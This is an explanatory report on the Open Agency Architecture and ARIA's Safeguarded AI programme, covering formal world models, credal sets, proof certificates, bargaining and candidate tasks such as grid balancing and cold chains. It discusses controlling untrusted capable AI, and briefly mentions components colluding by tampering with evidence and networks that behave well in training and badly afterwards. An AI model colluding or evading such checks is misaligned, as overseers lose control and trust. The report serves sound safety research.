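# The Open Agency Architecture: formal world models, stakeholder bargaining and time-limited AI policies

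## What the proposal says and what it assumes

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for using very capable AI systems without giving any of them open-ended control. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, published it in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI systems would help people write a formal model of the world and a formal statement of what the people affected want and want to avoid. Other AI systems would search for courses of action that provably stay within agreed limits in that model. A bargaining rule would select one of these, which would then run for a limited time.

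Dalrymple wrote the post to answer a question from his earlier essay, *AI Neorealism*: which strategy for building an AI system would best help people end the acute risk period ethically, without adding catastrophic risks worse than those they already face? The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI system that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. In the comments, he accepts that OAA is a compromise, or for optimists a contingency plan, and that in the long run people will need AI systems with a much deeper grasp of human values. He labelled the post an early draft.

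Dalrymple, by then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), replaced the draft with a programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He stopped using OAA as a proper name, though he still regarded the new programme as an open agency architecture. In November 2025 he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency had cancelled a planned award for specialised machine-learning research because he now expected general frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, published a second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it she moved that money into mathematical tools and judged timely international agreement on the original workflow less likely than before.

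### The debt to Drexler

The name comes from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Many of the high-level ideas are also his, according to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler contrasts an open agency with a unitary agent, which holds its own goals, forms its plans internally and carries them out itself. As a result, the agent is opaque to people, who may get only one chance to set its goals. In an open agency, people give goals as prompts to generative models, which produce many competing plans. Independent critics help to choose a plan, and separate systems carry it out in small steps, under schedules and budgets, while other systems monitor the results.

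Drexler has in mind tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which people already split among planners, managers and auditors. He sees nothing wrong with using a single agent to drive a car. He also cautions that the architecture describes roles, and that one large, arbitrarily capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. The division of labour therefore does not depend on keeping each part weak.

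Dalrymple keeps Drexler's division of roles but also requires a mathematical proof that the plan respects stated limits. Drexler instead expects safety to come from diverse critics, incremental action and frequent chances to correct course, all of which make imperfectly aligned systems more tolerable. Dalrymple's proof requires someone to first formally specify both the limits and the world in which they apply, and this causes much of OAA's difficulty. He also relies on Drexler's claim that people can make collusion among the AI components very unlikely, although he thinks this takes careful design and large ensembles of systems.

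### Modelling, planning and acting

Dalrymple divides the architecture into three top-level parts. The first learns a model of the world from scientific data and elicits wishes from human stakeholders. The second uses that model and those wishes to plan, and the third acts in real time.

Dalrymple's analogy is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and video games. MuZero learns a model of how one position leads to the next, then searches inside that model before it chooses a move. Dalrymple says it can probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, and takes this as a sign that a single black-box network, trained end to end on general data, is not always the most capable design. This is fairly modest evidence, because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner and, as Dalrymple concedes, nobody trained MuZero's model to be readable. Kolly and Segerie add that MuZero performs poorly at games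 like Stratego, in which the players hide their pieces from each other. The analogy shows that separating the model from the planner can work well, but it gives no reason to think that people could read such a model of an electricity grid, let alone an economy.

Readability is nevertheless the main reason for the separation. In the comments, Dalrymple says he wants to factor learned information through human understanding, so that what machines learn has large effects on the world only through what humans understand, except in the innermost loops of real-time action. Machines learn more than humans can understand, so some of that information would have to be discarded. He believes that enough would survive for world models, but not for policies, because the best way to play even a simple game can far exceed anything a human player understands. People would therefore read the world model and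 the goals, and rely on a proof for the policy.

### A battery that serves a hospital

An invented example, with invented numbers, makes the proposal's terms easier to follow.

A town owns a large battery that earns money when its controller buys and sells power. The battery is also the reserve for the town's hospital. The town's engineers can say only that the chance of a demand surge on any day is between 1% and 3%. They have three candidate policies for trading power from the battery. Policy A leaves the hospital without power in 5% of surges, policy B in 2% and policy C in 0.5%. With no controller, the hospital never loses power.

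A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that turns past observations and actions into the next action. Here its input might be the history of prices and battery charge, and its output "sell", "buy" or "hold".

A world model is a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and how they change, including in response to the AI system's actions. In Kolly and Segerie's account, it has two parts. An observation function maps the true state to sensor readings, which usually capture only part of it. A transition model maps a state and an action to the possible next states. A trajectory is one complete run through the model, recorded as a sequence of states and actions.

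Stakeholders are the people, groups and institutions whose wishes enter the procedure and who have a say in approving the result: the hospital, for instance, and the residents who share the battery's income. Their wishes, once written in the language of the world model, are the desiderata. From these comes the specification, the formal condition that a policy must provably meet. It usually takes the form of an upper limit on the probability of some defined harm. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis contains an example of such a limit, which in simplified notation runs:

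P(someone suffers harm under the AI controller, and the same person would have suffered none had the controller done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Both halves of the condition use the same draw of the unknowns. If a surge strikes on Tuesday in the world with the controller, it also strikes on Tuesday in the world without one, so harm that bad luck would have caused anyway does not count against the policy. In the town, the hospital never loses power without a controller, so every outage counts against the policy.

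The engineers' uncertainty about surges is what economists call Knightian, meaning that nobody can responsibly attach a single probability to it. An ordinary Bayesian model would still need one. If the engineers chose 2%, policy B would cause an outage on 0.04% of days (2% of 2%). A credal set keeps the whole range. It is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that any weighted average of two members also belongs to the set, and a guarantee must hold for every member. Policy B's daily risk then runs from 0.02% to 0.06%, and the engineers must compare the higher figure with the limit. Dalrymple calls such models "infra-Bayesian", a term from a larger and more difficult theory, but he mostly needs only the credal sets.

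The width of the set matters. One commenter under the 2022 post described the hope that the set would keep enough ordinary probability for reasonable policies to pass, and enough of the worst case for a dangerous policy to fail in at least one member. If the engineers admitted every surge probability up to 100%, perhaps no trading policy would be acceptable, but if they admitted only 1%, the guarantee would be worthless if that figure turned out to be wrong. The same commenter said that the proposal relies heavily on this choice, and that there should therefore be a small toy example. Dalrymple, by the commenter's account, agreed.

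A certificate is a mathematical object that shows that a policy meets its specification and is much easier to check than to find. Similarly, finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. The proof checker, a small program that people can verify in full, accepts or rejects certificates. Its result does not depend on where a certificate came from, so a powerful and untrusted AI system can search for certificates.

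The thesis contrasts this with the usual practice of testing a model on a finite list of questions. Such testing can reveal dangerous behaviour, but finding none gives little evidence about the inputs that nobody tried. A certificate covers every condition in the stated family, which for the battery means every surge probability from 1% to 3%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) later generalised the scheme to a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

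### The ten components

The 2022 post breaks the architecture into ten components. In the order in which information passes through them, they are:

1. An agenda-setting system, which helps the human representatives to agree on what principles and outcomes are open to negotiation in the first place.
2. Modellers, which are AI services that build the world model out of data and human ideas, so that the human share of the work becomes something like reviewing code. Some of them look for trajectories that the current model allows and that would greatly surprise a human expert, since these may point to errors in the model.
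3. A version-control system for the world model. It records every edit, who has reviewed it, where people defer to one another and where they have agreed to disagree.
4. Elicitors, which help people to express their wishes in the formal language of the model. Some of these services look for trajectories that satisfy everything written down so far and that people would still condemn.
5. A second version-control system, for preferences. Wishes refer to things in the world model, so when the modellers redefine "hospital demand", someone has to revise any wish that mentions it.
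6. Model-based reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error inside the model. It yields many policies, each suited to a different weighting of the stakeholders' wishes.
7. A verified simulator, which feeds the learning process with pessimistic runs, that is, with ways in which the current policy could go wrong. It uses a certified branch-and-bound algorithm, which divides the possibilities into regions, computes a bound for each and discards those that cannot contain the worst case. AI heuristics guide the order of the search and so affect its speed, but they cannot make a bound false.
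8. A bargaining solver. It calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks an outcome that nobody could improve on for one party without making another worse off. If the choice involves chance, the random numbers come from a source that anyone can verify.
9. A review process, in which stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide by weighted majority vote, or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers, whether to deploy.
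10. The deployed top-level policy. It works at a high level of abstraction and hands detailed tasks to narrow policies with very short lifetimes, whose reward functions it sets. For its picture of the world it depends on a large ensemble of state estimators that combine sensor readings, which makes it harder for components to collude by tampering with the evidence.

Dalrymple is less sure of this list than of the three-way separation behind it. He writes that his confidence in the specific components falls as the detail gets finer, although working them out made him more confident in the overall design. Most of them would be too elaborate for the town, where a few engineers could write the battery model in an afternoon and hold an informal review. The components are worth building only when the model is too large for one team and the stakeholders do not trust each other.

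Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to Drexler that if an AI system is split into services, either the services lack the core of intelligence and do nothing important, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the entire alignment problem. Dalrymple accepts the second possibility. He replies that in an open agency architecture this service is the planner, and that formal specifications with model checking direct it toward the intended objective.

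A commenter suggested that the hazard arises earlier, in the modelling, because the hard part of alignment is building a system that can gain understanding people lack without killing people. Dalrymple expects the modellers mostly to consolidate existing science. He assigns the much-faster-than-human ingenuity to engineering, which the planner does under the specification. Who is right depends largely on how much new science the chosen task requires.

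### The four assumptions

Dalrymple bases the plan on three hypotheses and a thesis. Each would be tested by a particular stage of the procedure.

According to the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, people can feasibly train an infra-Bayesian world model that only describes and predicts, and that specifies enough of the critical dynamics accurately enough for the task of ending the acute risk period. The hypothesis also includes the claim that a collection of humans can fully understand this model, in the sense in which humans understand existing science. No single person would have to understand all of it, just as no single person understands all of present-day science. Dalrymple calls the hypothesis speculative but finds it much more plausible than the main alternative, extracting what a finished end-to-end network knows. He had once criticized Stuart Russell's similar idea of provably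 beneficial AI on the standard ground that no formal model can prove anything about real effects, because the map is not the territory. By 2022 he had come to think that good enough maps are plausible, though quite likely only with credal sets.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the wishes. It assumes that finite trajectories in such a world model have a set of features that humans can understand, with values from minus infinity up to 0, and that if all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. It also assumes that technologies within reach of known science can, with high probability, bring all of them to 0. Each feature works like a penalty score whose best value is zero. In the town, one feature could be minus the number of hours the hospital spends without power. A footnote relaxes the condition for an initial period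 while the agent builds planetary-scale infrastructure, so that only the difference made by the agent's own actions would count.

The proposal requires far less than a complete account of human values. Dalrymple is looking for a property somewhere in the wide range between a bare rule against killing everyone and everything that humanity would endorse on ideal reflection. He is optimistic about finding one largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on a formal notion of boundaries, such as the one between a person and their surroundings. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

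The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that people could become able to use reinforcement learning to train policies whose performance an algorithm can bound with high confidence, given the world model and the safety desiderata. The algorithm is a symbolic model checker that works with infra-Bayesian models, and it must itself have been formally verified. Highly capable AI heuristics would help the checker, but they could affect only how much computation it needs, not its correctness. The hypothesis also requires all this to happen soon enough for a switch to the new strategy to be a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition", meaning that a group of actors large enough to carry out the plan would all gain by switching. Researchers have many explanations of why a trained network might behave well in training and badly afterwards. Dalrymple argues that a proof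 about the network's behaviour would rule out the bad behaviour, relative to the specification, whichever explanation was correct.

The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis holds that people can put time bounds on reinforcement-learning settings so that high-performing agents avoid lock-in (arrangements that nobody can undo). Dalrymple says he is "pretty confident" of it. He imagines that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy some number of decades, weighing the harm of certain kinds of lock-in over that period against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. Kolly and Segerie, writing four months later, mention a week as an example. They report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding desiderata that keep people safe for a few weeks, but they consider it risky to rely on such a partial solution for decades. A longer time bound therefore makes Deontic Sufficiency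 harder to satisfy.

### A flop rather than a catastrophe

Dalrymple thinks the plan would work if the four assumptions are true. He also claims that if any of them is false, the plan would fail in a way that people could detect before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This second claim is arguably more important for anyone deciding whether to try the plan.

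This is easy to accept for Model-Checking Feasibility. If nobody can find a certificate, no policy passes the proof checker or goes into service, and the coalition has lost time and money. Much the same applies if the modellers never produce a model that people can follow, or if the stakeholders cannot agree on what to forbid.

The claim seems to hold for failures that stop the project, but only partly for errors that remain in the model or specification after it is finished and approved. Suppose the true chance of a surge in the town is well above 3%. The proof checker would still accept a valid certificate for policy C, but the hospital would run a larger risk than anyone had agreed to. Similarly, if the specification covers the hospital but omits a patient at home on a ventilator, the proof could be sound even though the patient is unsafe. To catch such errors, Dalrymple relies on modellers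 that look for surprising trajectories, elicitors that look for objectionable ones, and human reviewers. These may well catch most omissions, but none of them proves that nothing is missing.

Kolly and Segerie describe a further difficulty, which arises before there is any policy to verify. The AI systems that build the world model must be close to general human ability. Kolly and Segerie estimate that this is beyond the level needed to publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference, which they take as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. A coalition that can build the world model therefore already has dangerous systems, and its competitors probably do too. Kolly and Segerie conclude that the plan requires robust global coordination. Without it, a catastrophe could come from elsewhere even if the project itself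 failed harmlessly.

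## Choosing a task that can be modelled and specified

The 2022 post is about one task, ending the acute risk period, but people would first have to see the method work on something smaller. When Dalrymple turned the proposal into an ARIA programme in 2024, he needed tasks on which teams could demonstrate the method within a few years. He gave seven criteria that such tasks would probably meet.

### The seven criteria

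1. Scalability. The task should come in many sizes, from almost trivial, through routine, to a size that nobody can handle today and that would be a game-changer if someone could. This excludes one-off problems, which give a team nothing small to practise on and no way to see how fast the difficulty grows.
2. Known in principle. Scientists should already agree, at least informally, on how the system works, and should be able to measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts or, less preferably, from slow computation. This excludes most open scientific questions.
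3. Predictable in principle. Small differences in the starting state should not swamp the result. This excludes forecasting the weather on a particular day next year.
4. A need for high trust. Unreliability should be what stops people from automating the task now. This excludes work such as advertising, where a mistake is cheap and a proof would add little.
5. No bias, or a plan for dealing with it. Dalrymple's example is a model of crime or social outcomes, which can hide bias in its structure and parameters even if everyone can read it. Without a plan, such tasks are out.
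6. Large-scale relevance. Automated control of the larger versions should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This excludes niche problems, however neat.
7. An existing baseline. People should already handle large versions somehow, even if roughly or expensively, so that a team can measure whether the new controller is better. This excludes tasks that nobody has ever performed.

The town's battery does well on most of these criteria. Engineers understand batteries, the hospital needs a reliable supply, and a simple trading rule could serve as the baseline. One battery is worth far too little, but a country has many, which also provides the range of sizes.

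Dalrymple wrote the criteria for early demonstrations, so they are stricter than the method requires. A task with no baseline or little money at stake may still be provable. Ending the acute risk period, OAA's original purpose, has no baseline because nobody has done it before. Success on tasks that meet the seven criteria would therefore be only indirect evidence about whether OAA could achieve that purpose.

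The list also omits whether people can say what would count as harm. The seven criteria cover whether people understand the system and can predict it, so a task could meet all of them and still have no usable specification.

### Three ways a task can be unsuitable

It is useful to separate three obstacles, because they have different remedies.

A task may be hard to model because nobody knows the rules by which the system changes (its dynamics). The modellers can express some ignorance with a credal set, as the engineers did with the chance of a surge. But if they know almost nothing, the set will be too wide to be useful, and only more science can justify narrowing it.

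Another obstacle is sensitivity to initial conditions, which can make a system unpredictable even when its rules are completely known. Suppose an error in measuring the starting state doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error grows a thousandfold. The forecast lasts about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Instruments twice as precise would add only two days. It is usually better to shorten the period the guarantee covers, to measure again and correct, or to make claims about averages instead of particular events. Dalrymple includes weather prediction among his candidate areas, so he presumably meant these more modest kinds of claims.

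The remaining obstacle is that nobody can define the harm. A perfect simulator would not help, because it would show what happens but not which outcomes to forbid. People can sometimes choose a narrower harm that they can define, but then the proof covers only that harm.

### Six tasks compared

A cryptographic library, the code that encrypts messages and checks signatures, is probably the easiest case. People wrote the rules of the programming language, so the dynamics are known exactly. The specification can be that each function returns what its mathematical definition requires. The library's running time can still reveal a secret key, so the model may have to include the processor as well as the code. Ammann's 2026 thesis makes cybersecurity the initial focus and lists such libraries among the possible applications. HACMS, a US defence research project, offers some precedent, since its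 formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers. But Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

Grid balancing, which means matching the supply of electricity to demand, fits the criteria nearly as well. Engineers know how power flows and already set limits on voltage and frequency, so much of the harm is already defined. Demand and weather are uncertain, but operators measure them constantly and can keep correcting. The main difficulty is the number of devices, which is the kind of difficulty Dalrymple wanted, but it is still serious. Ammann concedes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be intractable, and hopes that AI systems can learn certificates instead.

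Clinical-trial design could be a suitable task, even though nobody knows beforehand whether the drug works. Statisticians already bound the chance that a useless drug passes, for a given number of patients and a given rule for stopping early, without needing to know the drug's effect. The guarantee would cover the design of the trial, perhaps including how it allocates patients, but not the drug's unknown side effects.

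Epidemic control is harder to model and specify. Epidemiologists have good general models of how infections spread, but the rates depend on how people behave, and people change their behaviour when they hear about the epidemic. Forecasts with 10% and 12% daily growth differ almost threefold after 60 days. There is also no agreed way to weigh infections prevented against weeks of closed schools. Dalrymple included epidemiology in 2024, especially for comparing interventions. Ammann treats it as scientific modelling, where the aim is to make models easier to audit and more useful for decisions, not to certify an autonomous controller. She suggests that researchers in such fields may have to verify a model's consistency instead of its correctness.

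Both theses list robots in human environments as a possible application, but a household robot's task can be only partly modelled and specified. The mechanics of its arm are well understood, and a limit on how hard it may press against a person is easy to write down. But every home is different, children and pets are unpredictable, and no general formula separates rubbish from a child's drawing on the floor. A proof that the robot never hits anyone too hard therefore seems much more realistic than a proof that it does the chores without doing anything its owner would object to.

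Persuading people in conversation is the worst of the six. No accepted theory predicts how a particular sentence will change a particular person's mind, and small differences in wording or mood may matter a great deal. Even with such a theory, people would disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Kolly and Segerie mention a very persuasive chatbot as one process that stakeholders might choose for ending the acute risk period, but it would be a poor choice for the original plan, which depends on a specification.

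### The projects that ARIA funded

In its call for application projects, ARIA named energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare among the possible fields. Nine teams are taking part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple intended this first phase to find out what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's own tools were ready. It would therefore be unfair to expect this phase to produce finished controllers.

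Two of the teams are at Oxford. One, SAGEflex, works on "grid-edge" devices such as electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Great Britain's future grid may have millions more of them. The team uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to make local decisions that work well together. Grid operators have not adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The university announced that the team would write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions. The graded series roughly applies Dalrymple's scalability criterion. The announcement gives no results and does not include the specifications.

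The other Oxford project, BPAI, checks AI systems that run business processes. It uses probabilistic models and PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is in such a model. Suppose an AI clerk sends 2% of invoices down the wrong path and a later check catches 90% of those errors. The company then pays 0.2% of its invoices wrongly, which would meet a specification that requires less than 0.5%. PRISM does this sort of calculation for processes with far too many branches to follow by hand. Here too, the university describes a planned workflow and benchmarks but reports no measured results.

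HASH, a start-up, has published much more about SAILS, its project on the supply of medicines. In ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH describes its work in 2025: more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, a library of supply-chain processes that the team and its partners were turning into mathematical models, and synthetic data for testing those models. One proposed use is a controller for medicines that must stay cold, often between 2°C and 8°C. It would reroute or pause a shipment before the temperature left the permitted range.

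The world model for this controller would contain the past and forecast conditions at each stage of the journey, the possible interventions, how quickly the product degrades and whether a replacement is available. HASH gives four safety requirements, and they are not equally easy to formalise:

- The system must never let a customer receive a product that has failed, or that still needs assessment after a temperature breach. This is close to a formal condition already.
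- It must always detect a breach and respond correctly. Thermometers fail, so in practice someone would have to replace "always" with a probability.
- It must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a breach. This needs a comparison, presumably with leaving the shipment alone, and a decision about whether a tiny increase for one shipment can be worth a large reduction for another.
- When it redirects products, it must meet the overall needs of the business and its patients. This is a list of priorities that people have yet to agree on, rather than a specification.

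Temperature breaches cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by HASH, so the task easily satisfies Dalrymple's criterion of relevance. It is less clear whether it satisfies his criterion of trust. Many of the people HASH interviewed did not want full automation soon and preferred to approve or edit each decision, partly because they could not see the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendation. A certificate might help with that, but not with the rules on sending company data to outside suppliers or the lengthy security reviews that also slowed adoption. HASH expects that the route to verified controllers will probably begin with tools in a more supporting role. Its models and interviews lay the groundwork for a test of the method, but do not yet show whether a controller can pass one.

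Less is public about other teams. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* records a project with the drug company AstraZeneca that runs from January 2025 to November 2027. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, lists SAINTES, a University of Exeter project on decision support for energy systems.

When ARIA moved its applications work towards cybersecurity, it dropped the planned second phase for cyber-physical systems. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them. The change makes sense if the aim is to find tasks with exact models, but it removes the stage in which teams would have tried the method on a physical system at full scale.

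### Could it run a robot factory?

A reviewer commenting below Kolly and Segerie's explanation raises the more basic doubt that the tasks suited to the method may not include enough of the useful ones. The reviewer asks how anyone would prove that a superhumanly efficient factory for making robots is safe, and finds it implausible that the proposal could do so. Yet such a factory seems to the reviewer about the least that AI systems would have to manage to be useful. The reviewer raises similar questions about robots that do household chores, software that people run on their own computers and physical objects that AI systems design.

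As the reviewer understands it, OAA does not let people automate safety research safely, so they could not use it briefly and then rely on AI systems to invent something better. It would have to be a stable end state. An end state in which AI systems cannot run factories would be very costly, and companies and governments might reject it. The reviewer also doubts that a good enough simulation would be affordable, or that anyone could prove the relevant properties in it. Dalrymple had told Kolly and Segerie that building the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but the reviewer thinks it very implausible that the job would be that easy.

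The strength of the objection depends on what "safe" means for the factory. Engineers could plausibly prove that a robotic arm stops before it reaches a worker, because the arm, the worker and the fence around them all fit in a small model. Proving that the factory's products will never contribute to a disaster would require a model of everywhere the products go and everything people do with them. Similarly, a proof that a compiler translates programs correctly does not show that nobody will use those programs to do harm.

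Kolly and Segerie offer a partial answer to the problem of how much computation simulation needs. The world model would work at several scales and include the microscopic details of a room only when, for example, a robot was doing chemistry in it. They also argue that a verified AI system would be cautious enough to avoid risky physics experiments, so the model could leave out advanced physics. This seems reasonable for a factory that uses familiar methods. It helps much less if the factory is valuable because an AI system has invented new methods, since nobody can say in advance which details will matter.

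The objection therefore barely weakens the case for verifying cryptographic code, a cold chain or the town's battery, where a narrow guarantee is worth having by itself. It is much more serious for the claim that a coalition could confine its most capable AI systems to this method for years. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple suggests that it might be enough for verified systems to deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. But even that is far from certain if the method can't handle manufacturing, household work or most new software.

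The reviewer wanted small prototypes early, aimed at the most doubtful assumptions, and expected them to fail. Kolly and Segerie had proposed a prototype, a toy version of the video game Super Mario with infra-Bayesian uncertainty, and suggested modelling a smart electricity grid next. About two years later, one of the two reviewed the explanation and said he knew of no public version of the toy. He called the lack of prototypes his main reason for not recommending such agendas to policymakers.

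## Building the formal world model

Once people have chosen a task, they need a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system will carry it out. A proof about a policy covers only what the policy does in this model, so it does not cover anything the model leaves out.

### The parts of a world model

The model that Kolly and Segerie describe has three sets and two rules. For the town's battery, these might be:

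- A set of states, S. Each state records whatever the engineers consider relevant, such as the charge in the battery, the price of power and whether demand is surging.
- A set of actions, A: "sell", "buy" and "hold".
- A set of observations, O. The controller may not receive the charge itself, for example, but only a voltage from which it can estimate the charge.
- An observation function, S → O, which gives the sensor readings that each state produces.
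- A transition rule, S × A → C(S), which takes a state and an action and returns a credal set of distributions over the next state. Here C(S) is the collection of all closed convex sets of probability distributions on S.

An ordinary probabilistic model has the same parts, but its transition rule returns a single distribution. Kolly and Segerie also allow the next state to depend on earlier states. Engineers can usually get the same effect by including relevant history, such as how long the battery has been running hot, in the present state.

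In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple tried to assume as little as possible about the states and the dynamics. The set of states can be infinite, even infinite-dimensional, as long as it is σ-compact, meaning that a countable list of compact pieces (roughly, closed and bounded ones) covers it. The number line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover all of it. The dynamics can be any rule that can be used to infer something about one part of a trajectory from information about other parts. For example, "charge in minus charge out equals the change in charge" would count, even though it can't be used to predict tomorrow's power price.

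Dalrymple fixes the boundary between the AI system and its surroundings in advance. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, instead treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about. Dalrymple finds this philosophically promising, but he expects policies based on it to fail conservative safety requirements and thinks a fixed boundary is probably easier to compute with. The drawback of a fixed boundary is that the model includes events such as someone tampering with the controller's own computer only if a modeller thinks to add them.

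### What "1% to 3%" means

On any given day there is either a surge or no surge, so a probability distribution over the two is just one number, p. The engineers' credal set is {p : 0.01 ≤ p ≤ 0.03}. To find the risk that they can guarantee for a policy, they calculate the chance of an outage for every member of the set and take the largest:

worst-case daily risk = max over p in [0.01, 0.03] of (p × share of surges that cause an outage)

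For policy B, the largest value is 0.06%. The risk is proportional to p, so the engineers only need to check the two ends of the range. Checking only the corners works for any average over outcomes, because such an average always reaches its maximum at a corner of a closed, bounded convex set in a finite-dimensional space.

Policy B would cause about one outage every seven years at the midpoint of 2%, and about one every four and a half years at 3%. If the town's limit were between the respective daily risks of 0.04% and 0.06%, engineers using the midpoint would approve policy B even though its risk might well exceed the limit.

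The midpoint is not a neutral choice either. Suppose an engineer who knows only the range spreads her belief evenly over the daily probabilities from 1% to 3%, which gives an average of 2%. A colleague with the same evidence instead spreads his belief evenly over the average wait between surges, which is between about 33 and 100 days, and gets an average daily chance of about 1.65%. Dalrymple argues more generally that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, and concludes that a modelling language has to allow choices without probabilities.

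To predict more than one day ahead, the engineers apply the transition rule repeatedly. If the daily chance stays in the range and surges on different days are independent, the chance of at least one surge in a week is between 6.8% and 19.2%. Mathematicians call a general recipe for chaining steps like these a monad. Dalrymple wants a single monad that handles ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty together. His list of open problems adds partiality, the possibility that a calculation never finishes. Modellers can represent this by letting the probabilities add up to less than 1, where the shortfall is the probability of getting no answer.

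### From chemistry to institutions

Even the battery involves several scales. Chemical reactions inside the cells determine how quickly the battery loses capacity. Cables, switches and a cooling fan operate at the scale of machines. At the scale of institutions, the hospital schedules its operations and the town council decides who may overrule the controller.

No single simulation could cover all of this from the bottom up. Kolly and Segerie think modellers could leave out everything below quantum chemistry, but they note that simulating even one room molecule by molecule would take too much computing power. Modellers would instead have to pass summaries between models at different scales. A chemist might report that the battery will keep between 80% and 90% of its capacity next year, and the engineers would put that range into their model without modelling the reactions behind it. The summary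 would hold only under certain conditions, perhaps below 45°C, so the model also has to record those conditions.

Turan, Collins, Dalrymple and colleagues regard this joining of scales as the key technical question for a new modelling language. Their *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023) suggests starting with the treatment of time. A model that moves in daily steps needs only one transition rule, and applying it twice gives the result after two days. A continuous model needs a rule for every length of time, and the rules must agree, so that applying the three-hour rule and then the five-hour rule gives the same result as the eight-hour rule.

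Models of different subjects also have to fit together. An example in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis is a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. In a version with numbers invented for this report, a region's offices and shops normally draw 60 megawatts and its homes 40. Epidemiologists put the chance of a lockdown next month between 10% and 30%. Grid engineers estimate that a lockdown would cut demand from offices and shops by 20% to 40% and raise demand from homes by 10% to 20%. Total demand in a lockdown would therefore be between 80 and 96 megawatts, instead of the usual 100. Weighted by the chance of a lockdown, expected demand next month is between 94 and 99.6 megawatts.

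The arithmetic is easy, but joining the real models would take more work. The epidemic model might use differential equations, while the grid model runs in half-hourly steps. The epidemiologists might take "lockdown" to mean closed schools, while the grid engineers take it to mean closed offices. Software can check that one model's output is in the form the other requires, but people have to make sure that both sides mean the same thing by "lockdown". After that, the epidemiologists can revise their infection rates without changing the grid model.

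### Why not choose one modelling language?

Epidemiologists, grid engineers and supply-chain planners already have modelling languages that suit their subjects. Dalrymple's list of languages to unify includes differential equations, Markov processes (where the next state depends only on the present one), Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between stages of a process), several kinds of probabilistic program, and hybrid systems (which mix continuous change with sudden jumps).

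Dalrymple decided against asking everyone to translate their work into the most general of these. His reason comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that the world is endlessly complex and that people should build in methods for capturing its complexity instead of their own simple picture of it. An ontology is such a picture. It lists the kinds of things that exist, such as hospitals, cables and viruses, and the ways they can be related. Dalrymple wants a meta-ontology, a general framework in which people can write many kinds of model and join them. Differential equations already form a meta-ontology, but a narrow one. Ammann still aimed for a general framework in 2026, arguing that any single hard-coded language would limit the possible applications too early.

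Ammann and Dalrymple look to category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. In modelling, an object might be a type of information, such as "the state of the grid", and an arrow might be a process that turns one type into another. People can draw the processes as boxes and the information as wires. The rules of category theory give such a diagram a definite meaning that depends only on what is in the boxes and how the wires connect them. Ammann points out that Petri nets, circuits and hybrid automata are all diagrams of this kind, so she hopes a single framework can host them all.

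Category theory also helps with translating models. A functor is a translation that gives the same result whether modellers translate two models and then connect them, or connect them first and then translate the whole. Without this property, the predicted electricity demand could depend on whether the software translated or connected the models first.

The mathematics can keep a large model coherent, but making it accurate requires evidence about the world, such as data on whether a lockdown cuts office demand by 20% or by 40%.

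### When the order of two unknowns matters

Credal sets cause a technical problem for such diagrams. Suppose a model contains a fair coin and a switch, and nobody can assign a probability to the switch's position. The two match if the coin lands heads and the switch is on, or if the coin lands tails and the switch is off. If the program sets the switch first, the chance of a match is exactly 50%, whichever position the switch is in. If the program tosses the coin first, the usual mathematics of convex sets allows the switch's position to depend on how the coin landed, so the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. A diagram shows the coin and the switch as two unconnected boxes with no order between them, so it has no definite meaning.

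At a workshop in December 2023, participants in Dalrymple's programme asked whether variable names could fix this. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, gave such a solution by naming each choice that has no probability, so that every part of the model that uses the name refers to the same choice. They prove that this gives tighter bounds than the earlier method.

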